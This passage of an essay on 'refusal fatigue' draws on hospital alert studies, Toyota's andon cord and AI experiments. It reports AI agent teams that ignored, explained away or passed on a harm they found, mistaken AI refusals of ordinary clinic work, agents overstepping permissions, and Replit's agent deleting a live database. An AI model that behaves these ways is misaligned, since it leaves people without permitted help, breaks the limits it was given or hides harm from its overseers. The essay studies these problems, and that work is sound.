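The researchers had another AI model read the transcripts. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program and to discover that it was missing patients. When they discovered this, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it for another agent to fix. Differences in testing, discovering and attempting a fix statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. This doesn't prove that those behaviours caused the gap, because the researchers observed them rather than assigning them at random.

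One of the remedies tested was a rule that coders had to report any safety concern to the manager, who would decide what to do. Neither this rule nor having agents review each other's work reliably closed the gap. A likely reason is that agents can't report a problem they haven't found, and the ordinary teams discovered harm in only about 27% of runs on average.

Naming one coder as safety lead, responsible for the whole program's safety and able to change any coder's files, worked much better. On average, the share of sepsis cases caught rose by about 26 percentage points, compared with 24 for a single agent. Adding a written statement of the safety requirements brought the gain to 32 points.

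The remedy was weaker in a second task, which involved recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. A safety lead alone made almost no difference, while a lead and a written statement together closed about two thirds of the gap. Testing, discovering and attempting a fix also explained much less of the difference between teams and single agents.

Srinivasan and colleagues did not study refusals, and fatigue did not cause the teams' failures, since nothing in the experiment wore down agents that had started out attentive. People may also respond differently from Claude models. But the clinic has a similar problem. Staff each finish their own task, and nobody is responsible for the reliability of the records as a whole. Telling staff to report refusals might achieve little if they have already stopped reading them. Giving one person the job of checking the log and the authority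 to withdraw the checklist might work better.

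## What keeps objections informative?

Assigning one person to read the clinic's refusals works only if the refusals are worth reading. Hospitals, car makers and software companies have tried several ways to keep their warnings worth reading. Almost all of the evidence is about those warnings, so applying it to AI refusals is an inference.

### Removing low-value objections

Removing pointless objections raises the share that are justified and gives people more time to consider each one. In the clinic example, cutting mistaken refusals tenfold raised that share from 8% to 47%.

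Vanderbilt University Medical Center tried this with its "Clickbusters" programme, described in *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022). The hospital's 419 alerts fired 488,425 times a week. Staff accepted an alert 1.5% of the times one fired, or 9.1% of the times one interrupted their work. According to EHRIntelligence, an alert urging clinicians to recommend weight loss also appeared to an anaesthetist in the operating room.

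In two rounds of about three months each, 24 volunteers, many of them clinicians, picked and reviewed 84 alerts. For each alert, they looked at cases where colleagues had dismissed it, then checked the medical evidence and consulted the people responsible for that area of care. They left 32 alerts alone, modified 42 and turned off ten. The number of times alerts fired each week fell by 71,227, or about 15%. More than half of that drop came from turning off one alert about chronic care.

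The programme aimed for staff to act on 30% of alerts, up from 8%. McCoy and colleagues report no acceptance rate after the changes, so the known result is that the number of alerts fell. A higher rate would also have been hard to interpret, because acceptance would have risen from 1.5% to about 1.8% even if staff had ignored every alert that disappeared and treated the others exactly as before.

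The same problem affects more impressive results. *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance*, a review of 60 articles, includes two hospitals that filtered their drug interaction alerts. The last column below shows each hospital's number of alerts multiplied by its acceptance rate.

| Change | Alerts | Acceptance rate | Alerts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed "intermediate" alerts | 19,217 → 4,461 | 2.1% → 3.9% | about 404 → 174 |
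| Used recent potassium tests to filter alerts | 1,461 → 89 | 24.4% → 87.6% | about 356 → 78 |

Both acceptance rates rose sharply, yet clinicians accepted fewer than half as many alerts as before, assuming the two periods were about equally long. That drop may be harmless, because some of the lost acceptances could have been needless changes to good prescriptions. But the figures don't show that clinicians became more attentive. The 78 potassium alerts they accepted after the change could all be of a kind they had always accepted. To detect an improvement, a hospital would have to compare how clinicians responded before and after the cut to the kinds of alert it kept.

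Some evidence also suggests that removing less useful alerts is not enough. The primary care clinicians in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* used a system whose alerts their organisation had already reduced to fewer, more meaningful ones. They still overrode important alerts, including some about drug interactions likely to cause serious injury.

The work takes time and has to continue because new alerts keep arriving. Vanderbilt's organisers spent about 120 hours preparing, and volunteers each spent from two hours to more than 20. *Reducing Interruptive Alert Burden Using Quality Improvement Methodology* describes a hospital with a persistent rise in interruptive alerts and growing demand for more. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* reports interviews with hospital staff who agreed that they had too many alerts but retired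 few. Their organisation counted an alert as successful if it worked as designed, whether or not anyone found it helpful.

A clinic with an AI assistant has less control than Vanderbilt did, because it can't retrain a model that balks at the word "overdose".

### Making serious objections look different

If the refusal to backdate a note opens with the same apology as the refusals about painkillers, staff have to read further to learn that it matters. A distinctive format could let them see that immediately. It might also slow habituation, since people in the security-warning experiments stayed more attentive when the warnings' appearance changed.

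Hospitals do this by "tiering" alerts, or sorting them by severity and presenting each level differently. The most severe might fill the screen while minor ones appear in a sidebar. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* describes Paterno and colleagues' comparison of two hospitals. Clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe interaction alerts at the hospital with tiers and 34% at the hospital without them. A rate of exactly 100% is suspicious, though, because doctors may have had no way to override those alerts. If so, the rate doesn't show whether they paid attention.

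*Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance* describes a hospital where alerts rose from 1,087 to 2,630 between two eight-month periods, yet prescribers became about four times as likely to accept one. The hospital had introduced severity tiers, redesigned the display and tailored alerts to each patient's circumstances. Because it made these changes together, the improvement can't be attributed to tiering alone. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people respond better only when they get fewer warnings.

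Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019) report a less encouraging result in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*. They reviewed 39 studies and found no sign that tiering raised acceptance. However, they looked at acceptance across all of a system's alerts, and that average might not change even if tiering worked perfectly, because doctors would heed more of the severe alerts and fewer of the trivial ones. They deliberately excluded studies that changed a whole system but reported acceptance only for its most urgent alerts, because some researchers may have selected their most favorable results. The review is therefore weak evidence against tiering, but it also gives a reason to be wary of studies that report success.

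Overusing a severe warning label can destroy the distinction between serious warnings and minor ones. At the hospital studied in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, prescribers overrode most of the "very severe" alerts. The software often raised these alerts because it searched too wide a time window for conflicting drugs or ignored the patient's heart readings. A severe label can't make up for a poor rule for raising alerts. Suppose the clinic's assistant put a red banner on its 42 record-keeping refusals, of which 71% were justified. If it also put the banner on 100 of its other refusals, only about 23% of the refusals with banners would be justified.

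Someone also has to decide what counts as severe. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* reports no consensus on how many severity levels there should be or what to call them. Companies that supply the ratings have to assess each drug pair for a generic patient. An AI developer similarly has to set its rules without knowing the clinic.

The most useful distinction in AI refusals may be between "this whole subject is restricted" and "something is wrong with your request". Anthropic's system already gives operators a label when a filter blocks a request, so an operator could show users that such a block is not a judgement on what they asked. Users would then have less reason to discount a specific warning after a month of filter blocks. This would be easy to implement, but it needs testing.

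### Gathering small requests into one decision

A person who would skim 40 separate requests might read one summary of them. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than individual commands, though not necessarily for this reason.

Users can make many decisions at once by writing rules in advance. This worked badly in Yan's experiment, because people who wrote their own rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. That postponed most of the decisions, and people usually said yes when asked. Users in this group personally approved 133 of the 148 overstepping actions that went ahead. The rules also didn't reliably save time in the 18-action session, because writing them took much of the time people saved by answering fewer requests. Yan expects the savings to grow with longer use.

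Broad permissions have the opposite weakness, because they approve too much in advance. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, point out that each "always allow" widens what an agent may do and that nothing later narrows it. They attribute the deletion of a live database by Replit's coding agent in July 2025 to settings that gave the agent access to live systems during development work.

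It therefore seems safer to group existing requests than to decide in advance about ones nobody has seen. The clinic's assistant could list the 12 records it plans to edit, with the doubtful one at the top. The receptionist could then judge specific edits, although a doubtful one in the middle of a long list might be as easy to miss as the fortieth pop-up.

Objections can also go through another person. In *Detection of Drug-Related Problems through a Clinical Decision Support System*, pharmacists examined 3,612 valid drug alerts and passed on 1,070 recommendations to physicians, who accepted 65% of them overall and 71% of those that came from critical alerts. In Hussain and colleagues' review, sending alerts to someone better placed to judge them was the only design that seemed to raise acceptance. Prescribers accepted 62% of advice that reached them through a pharmacist or by some other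 route, compared with 39% of advice from pop-ups that interrupted them. Only seven studies used alternatives to these pop-ups, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Hussain and colleagues suggest that pharmacists filter out irrelevant warnings and deliver the rest politely, whereas some pop-ups used large red capitals. But calls from pharmacists changed few orders in the Pennsylvania trial. Filtering also takes a lot of work. In the alert study, pharmacists examined about five alerts for every recommendation that a physician accepted. An office could have staff review a narrow class of refusals, such as those about record-keeping, but a user who needs an answer may not wait for the review.

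### Stating a concern while doing the acceptable part

An assistant can carry out the acceptable part of some requests. The clinic's assistant could write up the visit under today's date, mark it as a late entry and explain why it didn't use the earlier date. The receptionist would then have a usable note and little reason to open another chatbot.

The assistant must say what it left out, whereas the "partial compliance" in Zheng and colleagues' experiment included no such disclosure. Votes on Chatbot Arena suggest that people dislike caveats much less than refusals, but they don't show whether people pay attention to the caveats.

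A rough equivalent in hospital software is an alert with a corrective shortcut, such as a button that halves an excessive dose. Hussain and colleagues found no clear sign that shortcuts raised acceptance of alerts. They also warn that shortcuts can seem more effective than they are, because a correction the doctor would have made elsewhere is made in the alert instead and counted as a success.

Attention can fade even when people are allowed to carry on working. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* followed a hospital whose alerts interrupted doctors as little as possible. Overrides rose over 18 months, especially among doctors who received more alerts. Fatigue would produce this pattern, but the rise alone doesn't establish that doctors were ignoring good alerts. It is still unclear whether interruption helps. *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance* lists two before-and-after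 studies in which interruptive alerts were accepted more often, and a review in which alerts that interrupted doctors' workflow were accepted less often.

Stated concerns could also be overused. Developers have a strong incentive to limit refusals because they annoy customers, but a sentence of caution at the end of an answer annoys customers much less. If the clinic's assistant added a concern to one answer in five, staff would see about 2,000 a year, nearly four times as many as the 543 refusals that wore them out. Staff also don't have to read a concern that appears below a finished note. It would probably help to put the concern before the work and include one only when the assistant changed or left out something.

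### Answering every objection

The best-known example of frequent objections that people still take seriously comes from Toyota's factories. A rope called the andon cord runs along the production line, and workers are expected to pull it when they notice or even suspect a problem. At the Burnaston plant, according to Toyota UK, a board then lights up with the workstation's number so that the team leader can go straight there. Lean Blog (2012) reports from a visit to a Toyota plant in Japan that the leader arrived within seconds and that there was about one leader for every eight workers.

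In *The triumph of lean production*, Schifferes (2007) reported for the BBC that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord 2,000 times a week. When one worker stopped the line over a badly fitted seatbelt, five colleagues gathered round and fixed it. Gemba Academy, citing Toyota's virtual tour, puts the Kentucky figure far higher, at 5,000 pulls a day, or two and a half for each vehicle built. The two counts may cover different years, lines or kinds of pull, but objections were routine on either count.

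The BBC report also covered a new Ford truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, where workers pulled their cord twice a week, which it attributed to generations of mistrust between workers and managers. In an updated version of Lean Blog's *2,000 vs. 2* (2007), Jeff Liker, co-author of a book on Toyota's culture, adds that Ford had created team leaders to respond to the cord. Its finance department compared the plant with another that built similar trucks without team leaders, and threatened to abolish the role unless its value could be proven. Liker still thinks the old culture was the main problem. He believes, but cannot prove, that the approach would have worked in time.

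Toyota is evidence that people can keep heeding objections even when there are thousands a week. It is weaker evidence that answering the objections is the reason, because the two plants differed in many ways and these accounts don't compare how quickly or carefully leaders responded as pulls became more frequent. The cord also has advantages that an AI refusal lacks. The worker who pulls it wants help and gets it, and the leader who comes is paid to do so and can see the seatbelt. A receptionist whose assistant refuses a request hasn't asked for an objection, has a queue at the desk and may have nobody to call.

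An AI version would need a named person to act as the team leader. This looks feasible for the clinic, since reading all 543 refusals at three minutes each takes about half an hour a week. The earlier estimate, that checking them all would take 27 hours and save only 22.5, treated each refusal as a separate event. If the reader notices early on that the assistant refuses requests about painkiller doses, and changes its instructions in a way that prevents 150 later refusals, reading the rest would take under 20 hours and still save 22.5. At a company with thousands of refusals a day, someone would have to respond to groups of similar refusals instead of individual ones.

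People can also learn from an answer that a refusal was right, which they seldom find out for themselves. If the manager told staff that a refusal had exposed a bad checklist and that the checklist was gone, they would have a memorable example of a justified refusal to weigh against the silly ones. Lean Blog (2026) argues that something similar happens with the cord. At its best, pulling it comes to feel like part of doing the job well rather than like a confession.

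### The case against fewer refusals

All of this assumes that an assistant should object less often, or at least less obtrusively, and there are good reasons to resist that.

Reducing refusals can remove justified ones along with mistaken ones, especially if developers cut those that people dismiss most. Frequent dismissal is a poor guide to which refusals are mistaken, because the share of alert overrides that were appropriate varied widely between the studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. Even a nurse who knows the maximum dose can type an extra zero, and *Development of a context model to prioritize drug safety alerts* cites a warning against switching off alerts for experts, who still make mistakes through distraction and forgetfulness.

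Sometimes it helps to interrupt people more. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* describes a health system that began displaying an alert about treating sinus infections, which had previously run silently. The share of patients who got the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% to 30%, while supportive care, which the alert was not meant to change, stayed about the same. Doctors typically took seven seconds to acknowledge the alert.

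One answer is that developers should have people judge a sample of refusals, then cut the kinds that are rarely justified rather than the kinds that are unpopular. The sinusitis alert fits that approach, because it had a narrow target and a clear recommendation. But judging is slow, reviewers disagree, and a kind of refusal that is right once in 500 times may be worth keeping if that one case would be a catastrophe. According to Gemba Academy, Taiichi Ohno, who developed Toyota's production system, said that a production line that never stops is either extremely good or extremely bad, and the same is true of an assistant that never refuses.

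A second objection is that people's annoyance doesn't show whether a refusal was wrong, since they often resent justified refusals too. Contentment is just as uninformative, since people in Yan's experiment felt about equally in control under all three permission systems, even though the one with user-written rules let through the most overreach. The objection is correct, so developers should not train models to refuse less just because users complain. But annoyance still matters, because people who leave for another chatbot can't learn anything from the refusals they no longer see.

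A refusal can prevent harm even if everyone ignores the warning in it, because it still withholds the information. A developer might reasonably accept thousands of mistaken refusals to keep its model from explaining even once how to make a pathogen more dangerous. In such cases, refusal fatigue is a side effect to manage rather than a reason to refuse less.

This argument is strong for help that is hard to replace, but not for the backdated note. Even where it holds, the barrier may make people less likely to heed the assistant's ordinary warnings if habituation spreads between similar messages. Making the barrier look different from those warnings might reduce this effect.

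### How to measure refusal fatigue

Ray and colleagues' proposal for alerts, a sustained fall in appropriate responses from a baseline, could become an experiment on AI refusals.

Researchers could recruit office staff to work in a simulated clinic for several weeks. Participants would have an AI assistant, a second chatbot and a records system they could edit by hand, so they could get around a refusal as easily as people do at work. Because the researchers would write the requests, they would know which refusals were justified.

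In the first few days, before any mistaken refusals, every participant would meet a test refusal like the one over the backdated note. The share who examine the problem is the baseline. The researchers would then assign people at random to different background rates, for example:

| Group | Justified refusals per 400 requests | Mistaken refusals per 400 requests | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few, mostly right | 8 | 2 | 80% |
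| Few, mostly wrong | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| Many, mostly right | 32 | 8 | 80% |
| Many, mostly wrong | 8 | 32 | 20% |

Weeks later, everybody would get another test refusal, as serious and as easy to check as the first, at a random moment. If the groups with many refusals did worse than those with few, regardless of precision, the likely cause would be habituation or overload. If the groups with mostly wrong refusals did worse, regardless of the number, people were probably discounting refusals. With one final test per person, the study would need just under 100 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 40%, and nearly 400 for a difference between 60% and 50%.

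The researchers should count what people do about the problem, such as checking the date of the visit, labelling the note as late or telling the manager. Counting clicks would miss much of this. Hussain and colleagues found three studies that measured responses to drug alerts both ways. Acceptance was 26%, 40% and 18% based on the buttons doctors clicked, but 41%, 66% and 47% when later changes in the patients' charts were also counted. Stated intentions, on the other hand, overstate what people do. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, clinicians who had good grounds for an override carried out their stated plans less than two thirds of the time. The researchers would also have to follow each request for a few days, in case someone drops it and then sends it again, as physicians did with cancelled orders in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*.

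Anyone who tracks the response rate should track other measures too. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* recommends recording how many alerts people see, how quickly they respond, why they override alerts and what happens afterwards. Ray and colleagues suggest checking whether a decline in the response rate coincides with overload, distrust or desensitisation.

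A real clinic could run a smaller version using fictitious patients, but the planted refusals would change what the clinic was trying to measure. If the assistant normally makes 45 justified refusals and 498 mistaken ones a year, planting another 45 justified ones would raise its precision from 8% to 15%. Planting only five would barely change its precision, but the clinic would then need to pool its results with those of many other clinics.

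The simulated clinic could also test a remedy. After the second test, the researchers would reduce mistaken refusals for everyone in the groups where most refusals had been mistaken, but tell only half of these people about the change. If only the people who were told start paying attention to refusals again, developers who improve their models will also have to persuade users that the refusals have changed.
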